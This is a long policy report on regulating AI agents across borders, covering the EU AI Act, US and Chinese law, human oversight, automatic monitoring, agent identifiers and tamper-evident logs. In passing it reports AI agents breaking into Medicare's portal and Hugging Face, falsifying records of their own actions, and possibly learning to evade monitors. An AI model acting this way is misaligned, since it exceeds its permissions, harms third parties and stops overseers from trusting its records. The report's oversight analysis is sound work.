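Most agents count as AI systems under the EU's AI Act, whose definition covers machine-based systems that operate "with varying levels of autonomy" and can influence "physical or virtual environments". But most of the Act's requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which either belong to certain regulated products or serve purposes in eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that tidies supplier records is not high-risk. The EU has also postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. For now, the Act governs agents mainly through its rules on the models they use.

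Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, considers the existing Act sufficient. There is a reasonable case for that view, since the definition is broad, the Commission can already act against the few developers whose models power most agents, and a new law would take a long time. The existing Act took more than three years, from its proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024.

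Gardhouse and colleagues disagree. They argue that the Act, which the EU wrote before agents were widely used, assumes that a system has clear limits when it goes on sale, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each company's responsibilities are easy to separate. In one of their examples, an agent's results in one office would have been a poor guide to its results in another. Anthropic set up the agent to run a vending machine, and an improved version did well in Anthropic's own offices. At the Wall Street Journal, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and bought live fish.

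The critics also see problems in the division of work between the AI Office and the national authorities that monitor products on the market. An agent built by one company on another company's model may concern both, and deciding which should act could delay a response while the agent is still running. They doubt that governments have enough technical staff, and think the Act's provisions on human oversight are poorly suited to agents.

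The Act can cover agents and still fit them poorly, so both sides could be right. Virkkunen's position is easier to defend for dangers that a developer can find by testing a model than for an agent that goes wrong in one customer's office. In the second case, restricting the model would affect every other agent built on it in the EU.

### American and Chinese rules

The United States, where most agent developers are based, has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University contrasts a voluntary federal process, set up by executive order, with the binding duties in California and the EU.

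The law firm Baker McKenzie finds few American statutes or rulings that mention AI agents, so courts mostly have to apply general laws. The firm expects them to focus on the people and companies behind an agent. Under a California law, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that others share the blame.

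A foreign victim of a break-in might get more help from the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which also protects computers outside the United States if their use affects American commerce. Courts have not settled how the Act applies to agents. When a large online marketplace sued the developer of a browsing agent, a district court provisionally rejected the argument that an agent may enter a site simply because its user may. That order is on hold pending an appeal. The Act also mainly covers intentional access, and an engineer who didn't know where an agent was going did not intend it to go there. In the supplier files example, the claim would be even weaker because the agent used a valid login.

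Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a bill in Congress, would require consumer agents to work within documented limits that the user can revoke and to keep records of what they do, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. The bill would probably not cover a trading firm's back-office agent. Scholars in the same survey disagree about how much the general law needs to change. Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven thinks tort law needs only targeted adjustments, such as treating flawed training data as a manufacturing defect. Christina Lee of the University of San Diego argues that courts have no clear basis for imposing some duties on developers, because agency law has no category for a company that continues to influence an agent after someone else has deployed it.

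China's main rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a foreign service breaks them, the internet regulator can have it blocked, so China does not need to enforce the rules abroad. The rules do not apply to a company that develops a model in China without offering it to the public there. They would therefore not help an Australian supplier harmed by a Chinese agent sold only for export.

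### Countries without a frontier developer

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines what governments in a position like Australia's have done for themselves. The twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, were chosen because no local company had trained a model above the computing threshold in California's law by 30 July 2026. France and Canada were borderline because Mistral AI and Cohere build general-purpose models there, but with less computing power.

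The researchers read the original texts, which included guidance, national strategies and draft laws as well as statutes. They recorded individual provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded confirmed absences, so that a blank would mean that a country had no such rule and not merely that nobody had looked. Their main counts were:

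- Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three areas, and eleven in all four, but only five had more than one provision in every area.
- Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI.
- Four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates older than general-purpose AI.
- Prohibitions concerned what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do.
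- Outside the EU, no jurisdiction had a binding duty on model developers to have their models evaluated.

The lack of a duty to evaluate models is the most serious of these gaps for agents built abroad. Many of the governments have set up bodies that can test models, but almost none of these bodies can act on what they find. The focus on prohibited uses also means that an authority often cannot act until someone has done harm.

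The study is a working paper. It counts a sentence in a strategy document and an article of a statute as one provision each, so its percentages could make a country with one strong law look weaker than a country with many guidance documents. The percentages also reflect what governments have written about general-purpose AI, which is only a rough guide to how they would handle a particular agent.

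Some of these countries may hope to benefit from the EU's rules without copying them, because a developer that changes its product for Europe may sell the changed version everywhere. Schwab and colleagues report disagreement over whether this will happen with AI. Sceptics say that the EU's data protection rules had this effect because companies had to rebuild their systems, whereas an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply the European paperwork only in Europe. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that a separate version for each market would cost too much. For agents, whether other countries benefit probably depends on the duty. Safer training benefits customers in every country, but a European regulator's right to see documents doesn't directly help an Australian regulator.

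The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose scepticism the study was designed to test, thinks these states should concentrate on how companies deploy AI. They have authority over deployers in their own territory, but Australia's difficulty in the example is that the deployer is in Singapore.

### A treaty with one party

An international treaty could fill some of these gaps. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) reports 21 signatures, including those of the United States, Canada and Japan. But the treaty is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human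 Rights* showed only one, by the EU, in late October 2026.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article that draws on the work of the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, offers two explanations for the delay. Signing a treaty is easier than getting it through ministries and a parliament. Governments may also be wary of the Conference of the Parties, which would start work once the treaty took effect. It would interpret the text and monitor how members applied it, though it would not be a court and could not impose penalties. In the meantime, countries that have signed must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

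Even if it were in force, the convention would add little to anyone's authority over commercial agents. It applies fully to public bodies and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a government may choose between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway promised to apply the principles, and Ukraine promised to take other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the principles through the AI Act, so ratification does not noticeably extend its authority over foreign developers. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expected the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effect.

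### What general international law adds

Without a treaty in force, states have to rely on rules much older than AI. The most basic is sovereignty, which forbids a state to interfere in another's territory or government. Just Security applies it to a state that uses AI agents to cause physical harm or disrupt democratic processes abroad. The rule doesn't bind companies, so if a private company's agent breaks into a foreign government's website, the company's home state has violated sovereignty only if the break-in counts as the state's own act.

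The usual tests for whether a state is responsible for an act come from articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. A state is responsible for its own officials and agencies, even when they exceed their instructions. It is also responsible for companies when they exercise governmental powers or act under its instructions, direction or control, and for conduct that it later adopts as its own. Regulating a company does not by itself make a state responsible for what the company does. A state whose defence ministry sent an agent into a foreign network would therefore struggle to escape responsibility by saying that the agent had exceeded its instructions. OpenAI's agent in the Medicare case was working for a private company, and there is no published evidence that the American government directed it.

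A state can still be at fault for failing to prevent harm that starts on its territory, under a duty lawyers call due diligence. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged British warships. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to give a warning, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. In Just Security's interpretation, the duty would cover harm by AI agents to companies and individuals abroad as well as to states, whether the cause was a malfunction or misuse. Governments disagree about whether the duty binds them online. Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific due diligence rule for cyberspace.

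These rules can leave no state responsible for an agent's unforeseen act. The Singapore firm's agent does not act for any state, so no state is directly responsible for the overwritten files. Due diligence requires only reasonable care against harm that a government knew or should have known about. If the developer's engineers did not expect the agent to mistake those files for duplicates, officials in Washington could hardly have expected it. Australia would then have no state to hold responsible, though the supplier could still sue the companies.

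This gap should narrow as the evidence accumulates. A government only has to foresee that agents of this kind are likely to enter servers without permission, not which server an agent will enter. After the disclosures of 2026, the United States would struggle to claim that such a break-in was unforeseeable. The precautions that reasonable care would then require are much less clear. The American government might say that voluntary commitments by its companies are enough, and Australia might answer that reasonable care required binding limits on testing.

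### When a home state switched off a model

A developer's home state can cut off access to a model in other countries, as the United States did in June 2026. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

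The letter gave no details of the security concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and said the technique had turned up only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Outsiders could not check this account against the government's, because the government had not published the order or its reasons.

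The legal basis was also uncertain. A separate article in Just Security names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs an export licence, as it had done fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog expresses doubt that giving someone access to a model amounts to exporting or releasing it.

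Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access the next day. Only Fable 5 was off for everyone for 18 days, although many accounts say that both models were. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that a group of American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June. Tech Policy Press quotes a Commerce letter allowing approved organisations to give their foreign employees access as well.

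The order stopped the models abroad within hours. Anthropic had disabled both worldwide by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, an American think tank that opposed the order. If the Singapore firm's agent had been running on Fable 5, it would have lost its model by midday on Saturday, local time, perhaps with half the supplier records moved. Neither Singapore nor Australia would have had any say in the decision. Greenberg Traurig warned companies that the controls could also apply to agents and internal tools that automatically send requests to a restricted model. Some customers would therefore first have had to find out which of their systems used it.

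The R Street Institute objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. In June, Anthropic's control over access was equivalent to one, because customers could use the models only through services that the company could switch off. The objection is much stronger for models whose weights anyone can download, since no government can recall the copies.

The order was also poorly targeted. It did not cover Anthropic's other models, so the Singapore firm could have moved its agent to one of them and kept the same instructions and the same login to the Australian server. Customers who had done nothing wrong lost a product they relied on. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

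Australia would have needed a much narrower order to protect its supplier, one that stopped only one customer's agent. The developer could probably have carried it out that night by suspending the Singapore firm's account. But export-control law gives a foreign regulator no right to request such an order, and the American officials who could ask the company for help would have had no clear duty to do so.

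## Can people still oversee systems that act alone for hours?

People can still oversee such systems, mostly by deciding beforehand what an agent may do rather than by watching it work. An agent can take hundreds of steps while the person responsible is in a meeting or asleep. The EU and Singapore have both set out what human oversight should achieve, and neither requires a person to approve every step.

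### What the EU and Singapore ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act obliges companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
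- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight measures to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Otherwise the article does not specify how many people should watch a system, how often they should check it or how fast they should react.

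The high-risk rules, including Article 14, do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates that law to 27 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. It will still not cover an agent that tidies supplier records.

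Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched guidance specifically for agents in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do "becomes impractical at scale". IMDA advises companies to require human approval at important points, especially before irreversible acts such as deleting data, making payments or sending messages. It also advises them to train the people who give approval, check whether those people are still paying attention, and set up automatic alarms. The framework is much more specific than Article 14 and covers ordinary business agents, but it is only advice.

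### Three ways to oversee one agent

The trading firm in Singapore had three ways to oversee its agent, which overwrote several hundred of an Australian supplier's files one night.

It could have required approval of each act. The agent would propose an overwrite and wait for an employee to read the command and accept or reject it. The employee would have no fixed deadline, but the job would be held up until they decided, and an agent that works at night would need someone awake to answer it. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, describes a milder version in the Singaporean framework. Its programming agent can read files freely but has to ask before it edits one or runs a command, and it explains complicated commands in plain language. To spare users constant requests, permission to edit lasts for a whole session and permission for a command can be permanent.

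Requiring people to approve each action fails when they tire of it and start clicking yes. It can also fail with an attentive employee, because each request may look harmless on its own. Replacing one duplicate file is routine, and the employee would have had to open the files to see that they were not duplicates.

The firm could instead have asked people to review only selected actions. Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, scores each type of internal IT request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether human review is realistic. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of them biweekly. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent sends an engineer a diagnosis and a proposed repair, then waits for approval. The agent does not handle the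 remaining 10%, which include security changes.

An engineer who approves a repair can take as long as the agent can wait, while an auditor may see an act days after it happened. The weak point is deciding which acts need approval first and which can be left for an audit. If the trading firm had classed the removal of duplicates as minor and reversible, nobody would have looked at the overwriting until the next audit. The agent's written reasoning might also mislead the auditor, as IMDA warns that such reasoning may not faithfully explain what the agent did.

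The firm's other option was to set limits in advance, with alarms. Terminal 3, a data company in Hong Kong, says it does this with an agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets which employee records the agent may use and how much it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against those limits, blocks anything outside them and records the attempt. With limits like these, nobody has to watch the run, and a person may see only an alarm or, later, the log.

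Alarms require the fastest response. If the trading firm's agent overwrote one file every two seconds, it would overwrite 400 files in about 13 minutes, before an engineer who took 15 minutes to answer an alarm could stop it. An automatic halt after 20 overwrites would limit the damage to those 20 files. For serious alerts, IMDA suggests pausing the agent until someone has assessed the problem, and refusing an action by default if the person who should approve it can't be reached.

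Limits do not help when an agent does damage within them, as this one did with a valid login and permission to change files. People can also misjudge an alarm, as OpenAI's staff did when they let the hacking test continue in June. Supervision of an agent that runs for hours still has to rely mainly on limits, because they are the only one of these arrangements that operates at the agent's speed. A public authority can also inspect written limits before the agent starts.

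### How much could people read?

Reading everything an agent produces takes more time than most firms or authorities have. OpenAI's agents exchanged about 70,000 messages and files on their improvised board before and during the Hugging Face attack. One person spending 30 seconds on each would need about 583 hours, or 73 eight-hour days. Finishing within three days, roughly as long as the attack lasted, would take 25 people.

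Sampling reduces the work in proportion, but how much it misses depends on how common the problem is. If a reader picks messages at random and always recognises a bad one, the chance of finding none at all is roughly as follows:

| Share read | Reading time | Chance of missing all, if 1 message is bad | If 10 are bad | If 100 are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 hours | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 5% | 29 hours | 95% | 60% | Under 1% |
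| 25% | 146 hours | 75% | 6% | Almost none |
| All | 583 hours | None | None | None |

A small sample is good for detecting widespread misconduct. About 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so someone who picked a dozen agents at random would almost certainly have included an attacker. But a small sample would probably miss a single message in which an agent shares a stolen password. Sampling also removes messages from their context, and a request that looks innocent alone may look suspicious after the ten before it.

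The assumption that readers recognise every bad message is optimistic. If they recognised only half, the chance that they would catch none of the 100 bad messages by checking a 1% sample would rise from 37% to about 61%.

### How well do people catch a machine's errors?

Experiments suggest that people catch fewer errors when a machine is usually right. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students operated a simple flight simulator with instruments that correctly showed events needing a response. Half also had a computer aid that warned them of these events. When the aid failed to give a warning, the students who relied on it responded to 59% of the events, compared with 97% for those who had never had an aid.

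People seem to oversee an automated system less well when its performance is steady. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people carry out simulated flight tasks while an automated system monitored the engines. Participants noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it varied. In a second experiment, where watching the system was their only task, people detected its failures well.

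Professional experience helps people catch an AI system's errors, but not reliably. Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

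None of these experiments involved an AI agent. The tasks were short, and a radiologist judging one scan has an easier job than an engineer reconstructing a night's work from a log, so people would probably oversee agents less well than these results suggest. The 1993 study is somewhat encouraging, because it suggests that people can monitor well when they have no other task.

That finding raises a problem for Article 14, which makes the company that builds a system responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, because the deployer decides how many other tasks an overseer has. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law's focus on the builder does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty to enable awareness will be hard to enforce.

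IMDA proposes measuring reviewers' attention. A company can track how long its reviewers take and how often they reject or change what an agent proposes. If they rarely do either, they may be approving requests without checking them, or the agent may make few mistakes. The company could tell which by planting known errors among the requests and counting how many its reviewers catch. An authority could ask for that figure without reading any of the company's logs.

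### When a stop button is not enough

A stop command prevents further acts but does not undo earlier ones. This matters little for a misplaced calendar entry, which the agent or its user can move back. But a payment may already have left the bank, and an email can't be taken back once the recipient has read it. Stopping halfway can also cause harm. If an agent is stopped after deleting old records but before writing the new ones, its customer is left with neither, which is why Article 14 requires a halt in a safe state.

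Undoing the damage, which engineers call a rollback, is harder when several firms are involved. The Australian supplier could restore its files from the previous night's backup, but it would lose any genuine changes made since then. If its ordering software had already used the damaged records to buy stock from a fourth company, restoring the files would not cancel that contract. If the Singapore firm's agent had handed part of the job to an agent run by another company, stopping the first agent might not stop the second. Trading firms on securities markets already have stop controls, but each firm can normally switch off only its own systems.

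Postponing an irreversible act is usually easier than repairing the damage afterward. The agent could have moved the suspected duplicates to a separate folder for a week and let the supplier object before anything was deleted. This uses storage and takes time, but it lets a human reviewer prevent a mistaken deletion. Delay does not work for acts that are only useful if done quickly, such as blocking a fraudulent payment.

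### Is supervision after the event still useful?

Public authorities mostly supervise companies by examining what has already happened. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that this no longer works to manage risk when companies use agents. Regulation relies on companies being able to foresee the risks of their activities, control them and explain their failures. With agents, the deployer may not know what weaknesses the developer found, and the developer does not know how the deployer will use the model. An agent's account of its own reasoning is unreliable, and one breach is weak evidence of whether the agent will do the same thing again. The regulator therefore learns less from each failure, which it examines only after the harm has occurred.

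The paper, by a law professor at Queen Mary University of London and five postgraduate researchers, examines four areas of regulation.

Data protection law looks the strictest, because companies breach it whenever they fail to achieve set results, whatever the reason. When a Dutch tax authority's scoring system wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters, the data protection regulator rejected the authority's defence that no human had decided to discriminate. In practice, though, the absolute duty becomes closer to a duty of care, because regulators often go easier on companies that followed official guidance and struggle to justify heavy penalties for isolated failures.

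British financial regulation also sets results for firms to achieve and makes senior managers personally responsible. But agents built on similar models may all make the same move at once, so each firm's records could look normal while the market as a whole was in trouble.

Online platform laws in the EU and Britain are based on the assumption that users supply the content. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, could examine how the platform X dealt with illegal AI-generated images that its users might encounter, but not how the separate Grok service had created them.

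The EU's AI Act relies heavily on prescribed procedures. An official can confirm that a company tested and documented a system without finding out whether the procedures made it safer. Deployers must suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it may pose a risk, but this helps only if they notice the risk.

Reed and colleagues want people to supervise AI systems while the systems are running. Human reviewers would have immediate access to logs and test results, a clear route for escalating problems and possibly the power to suspend a system. Regulation would also reach the companies that supply the AI, either directly or through contracts. Britain's financial regulator already requires firms that outsource IT services to ensure that it can access the supplier's data and premises. The paper suggests judging an agent by whether it performed at least as well as a human would have,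 until better measures exist.

This is harder for foreign suppliers, as the paper admits. Their home governments may object, and British plans to cooperate with a supplier's own regulator depend on the supplier having one with similar rules. The paper also suggests that major AI companies might analyse the risks themselves, because regulators may lack the expertise. Microsoft, which sells AI services, funded the research project, so that suggestion may deserve some caution. However, the proposal to regulate suppliers is unlikely to suit Microsoft.

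Britain's regulators are more confident in existing law. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together the authorities for competition, finance, data protection and communications, published a paper on agents in March 2026. According to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, all four consider that their rules already apply to agents, and none will accept "my agent did it" as a defence. Under existing data protection law, when an automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, a person who is present but cannot really intervene does not count as human involvement.

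There is a good case for relying on these duties. A company that must pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to set sensible limits, and it knows its own business better than any official. The regulator does not have to understand the agent. Reed and colleagues answer that such duties can also discourage monitoring, because a company that monitors closely creates evidence against itself, while one that barely looks can claim ignorance. This objection is serious for laws that punish a company for what it knew or should have known, but much weaker where the company is liable for the result regardless.

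The paper's argument also rests on legal reasoning, with little evidence on how often supervision of agents has failed. Its enforcement cases mostly concern older systems, and it concludes that the basic tools of regulation remain appropriate. Existing duties probably suffice when the damage is modest, the victim can get compensation and the responsible company is within the regulator's reach. The Australian supplier can't count on those conditions, because the company that chose the agent's limits is in Singapore. Compensation, however generous, is also not enough when the harm is irreversible.

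### Using AI to supervise AI

Authorities can use software to review what people cannot read fast enough. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has used agents to look for harms to consumers such as drip pricing, in which a seller adds unavoidable fees late in a purchase. According to Digital Watch, the March paper raises the idea of "transparency agents", which would monitor and record dealings between other agents. The Mills Review, a 2026 study for Britain's financial regulator, recommended that the regulator develop a supervisory system built on AI agents. Reed and colleagues say such a system should also look for problems that spread across many firms through shared models and cloud services.

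The potential gain is large. Suppose that 100 of the 70,000 messages are bad, and that a tool detects 95 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. People would then need to read about 800 messages, which would take under seven hours. A random sample of 800 messages would contain, on average, about one bad message.

The tool itself needs supervision because it may share the weaknesses of the agents it watches, particularly if both use the same underlying model. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack faced this problem when they used one of the models involved to analyse the records. Reed and colleagues also note that training may lead agents to find ways around monitoring, in which case the five missed messages might be the most important.

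Supervising the tool should still be easier than supervising the agents. It only needs to read and flag messages, so an authority can deny it the power to change anything. Officials can test it with planted examples, compare it with a tool built on another company's model, and read a random sample of the messages it did not flag. These checks would catch common failures more reliably than rare or deliberate ones. If the authority lets the tool suspend agents automatically, a false alarm could halt a hospital's deliveries or a bank's payments, so the tool would then need limits and a person accountable for it, like any other agent.

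## How could an authority identify an agent and reconstruct what it did?

An authority could identify an agent and reconstruct what it did if the agent carried an identifier that outsiders can check and the companies involved kept records that nobody could alter without detection. Engineers already have most of the tools, but few developers had adopted them by the end of 2025. Legal procedures may also make an authority wait months for records held in another country.

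In the example of the overwritten supplier files, the Australian server would have recorded a valid login and the time of each change. An investigator would also need to know that an agent had used the login, which agent it was, who had put it to work and what it was allowed to do. To find out why the agent mistook the files for duplicates, the investigator would need a trustworthy record of its earlier steps.

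### What an identifier contains

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID made up of a unique string of characters and a set of attributes, which are any facts that could help people who deal with the agent. Each ID belongs to an instance, which is roughly one session of one system with one user. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them, so an investigator would learn little from an ID for the model alone. Similarly, an investigator can use an aircraft's tail number to find the history of that particular aircraft.

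The paper suggests linking each ID to a description of the system, a database of its past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that started it or that it started. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent starts several others to make them. Police who had the ID from a single call could follow the links back to the first agent and, probably with a warrant for the companies' logs, to the user.

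Connecting an agent to a real person or company is a separate step. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls this identity binding. Someone verifies the identity and links it to the agent, but does not have to publish it. A car's number plate is similar, in that anyone can read it but not everyone can look up the owner.

An authority that knows who is behind an agent still needs to establish what the agent was allowed to do. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports on a November 2026 webinar at which Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank rated national ID systems as good at confirming who approves an action but weak at proving that someone may represent a company. Nobody has yet built a way to confirm that a particular action falls within an agent's authority. Eichholtzer wants a record of every grant of authority,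 showing who gave it, on whose behalf, which acts it permits, how long it lasts and whether the agent may pass it on. With such a record, the investigator in Australia could quickly see whether the agent had broken its limits or the trading firm had set bad ones.

### One request, from issue to revocation

Suppose the trading firm and the supplier had both adopted a scheme of this kind. A single overwrite might then go as follows:

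1. The trading firm in Singapore registers its agent with an issuer, which could be a company or a public registry. The issuer confirms that the firm exists, gives the agent an ID that expires after a day, and publishes a public key for it. The firm's software keeps the matching private key.
2. The software sends the agent's notes to the American developer's model, which runs in Ireland, and asks for the next step. The model replies that two files are duplicates and that the agent should overwrite one of them.
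3. The software sends the overwrite command to the Australian server with the ID attached, and signs it with the private key.
4. The server tests the signature against the public key. The test fails if someone altered the signed command on the way or used a different key. The server also asks the issuer whether the ID is still valid, and checks that the agent has permission to overwrite files.
5. The server carries out the command and records the ID beside it.
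6. In the morning the supplier finds the damage and reports the ID. The issuer revokes it, and every server that checks with the issuer refuses the agent's next request.

*IDs for AI Systems* mostly assumes that the company running an AI system for its users would issue the ID. That works for a product such as ChatGPT, but less well when a customer builds its own agent, because the model's developer then sees only separate requests to the model. In this case, the trading firm therefore has to start the process.

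The agent in this example would have passed every check and still overwritten the files. William Zhang of the World Bank compares the problem to hosting a party for teenagers, where checking names at the door does not prevent trouble inside. But the supplier would have known from the ID whom to call. Other companies could also have used the ID to shut out the same agent, which the supplier cannot do for them by blocking one login.

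Revoking a credential does not stop the agent, which keeps running until the firm switches it off, and it has no effect on a server that never checks for revocation. Short expiry times help because an old credential stops working even if nobody has noticed a problem.

Many agents borrow a human's login, as the one in the example did. Staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warn in *Back to the Future* that this makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. Many of the digital keys that agents carry also work for anyone who holds them. NIST's staff want each agent to have its own credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. If an agent is used across borders, other companies must also be able to look it up. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which have meaning only within one organisation's systems,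 from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. If the trading firm numbered its agents internally, the Australian server could not look up those numbers.

### What developers disclose

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined 30 widely used general-purpose agents, using public information up to 31 December 2025. They recorded 45 facts about each, and found the following:

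| Practice | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |
| Publishes a stable label and internet addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| Imitates ordinary human web traffic | 6 |
| Signs its requests cryptographically | 1 |
| Shows users a detailed record of its actions and reasoning | 10 |

The agent that signed its requests was OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. The researchers also looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, such as outside test results, and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries.

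These figures describe what companies publish. The researchers did not test the agents, and a blank entry may mean only that a company keeps the information private. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. Developers may also have improved since 2025. On the other hand, the index leaves out systems that companies use only internally, and the agents that broke into Medicare's portal and Hugging Face were in internal tests.

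Developers have a commercial reason not to identify their agents. A website can block an agent it recognises, so a developer that labels its agents honestly could lose customers to one that doesn't. The makers of Browser Use, one of the agents in the index, advertise that it browses "like a human". Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity, an AI search company, because Perplexity's browsing agent did not identify itself.

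Websites and governments could change that incentive. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests that websites could limit how fast visitors without an ID can send requests, and that governments could require banks to ask for an ID before an agent makes a large payment. The second idea is especially useful to affected states. Australia, for example, can't easily order a foreign developer to label its agents, but it can tell Australian banks which agents to accept.

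### What a log records, and whether to believe it

An activity log is a record of an agent's inputs and outputs. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) suggest that it could include the agent's tool use, written reasoning, memory changes and any further agents it starts. The company that runs the agent can record all of this. A service that the agent visits can record only the requests it receives, but its records are better evidence of what the agent did there. An investigator who has both can check one against the other. If the trading firm's log shows that the agent moved a file and the supplier's server records show that it overwrote one, at least one of the records is wrong.

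Software can make tampering detectable by giving each log entry a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from that entry and the fingerprint before it. Editing an entry then changes its fingerprint and all the later ones. A company holding the whole log could recalculate them all, so it should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outsider. The outsider learns nothing about the log's contents but can later prove that the log has been altered.

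This method cannot reveal an action that the software never recorded, and it protects false entries as well as true ones. The agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified some records of their own actions, so software that an agent cannot alter should write the log. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), includes how to make agents' logs verifiable among its open questions.

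A log is also useless if the company has already deleted it. Some cloud companies promise business customers that they will not keep records of requests to a model. Under its version of this promise, Google kept them for 72 hours, according to *Visibility into AI Agents* in 2024. OpenAI still had its test records when it searched for break-ins, but Australia did not hear about the Medicare case for 83 days. If a customer's agent had done the same thing under a 72-hour rule, the records of its requests to the model would have been deleted about 80 days before Australia heard about the case.

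### Getting a log from another country

The evidence about one overwritten file would be in four countries:

| Record | Who holds it | What it adds | How an Australian authority could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server log | Supplier, Australia | Time, login, agent's ID, file changed | From the supplier, under Australian law |
| Agent's log | Trading firm, Singapore | Instructions, permissions, each step | By asking the firm, or through Singapore's authorities |
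| Request and reply | Developer, United States | What the model read and answered, if the developer kept it | By asking the developer, or through legal assistance |
| Machine and traffic records | Data centre, Ireland | Which machine ran the model, and when | Through Ireland's authorities, subject to EU data protection law |

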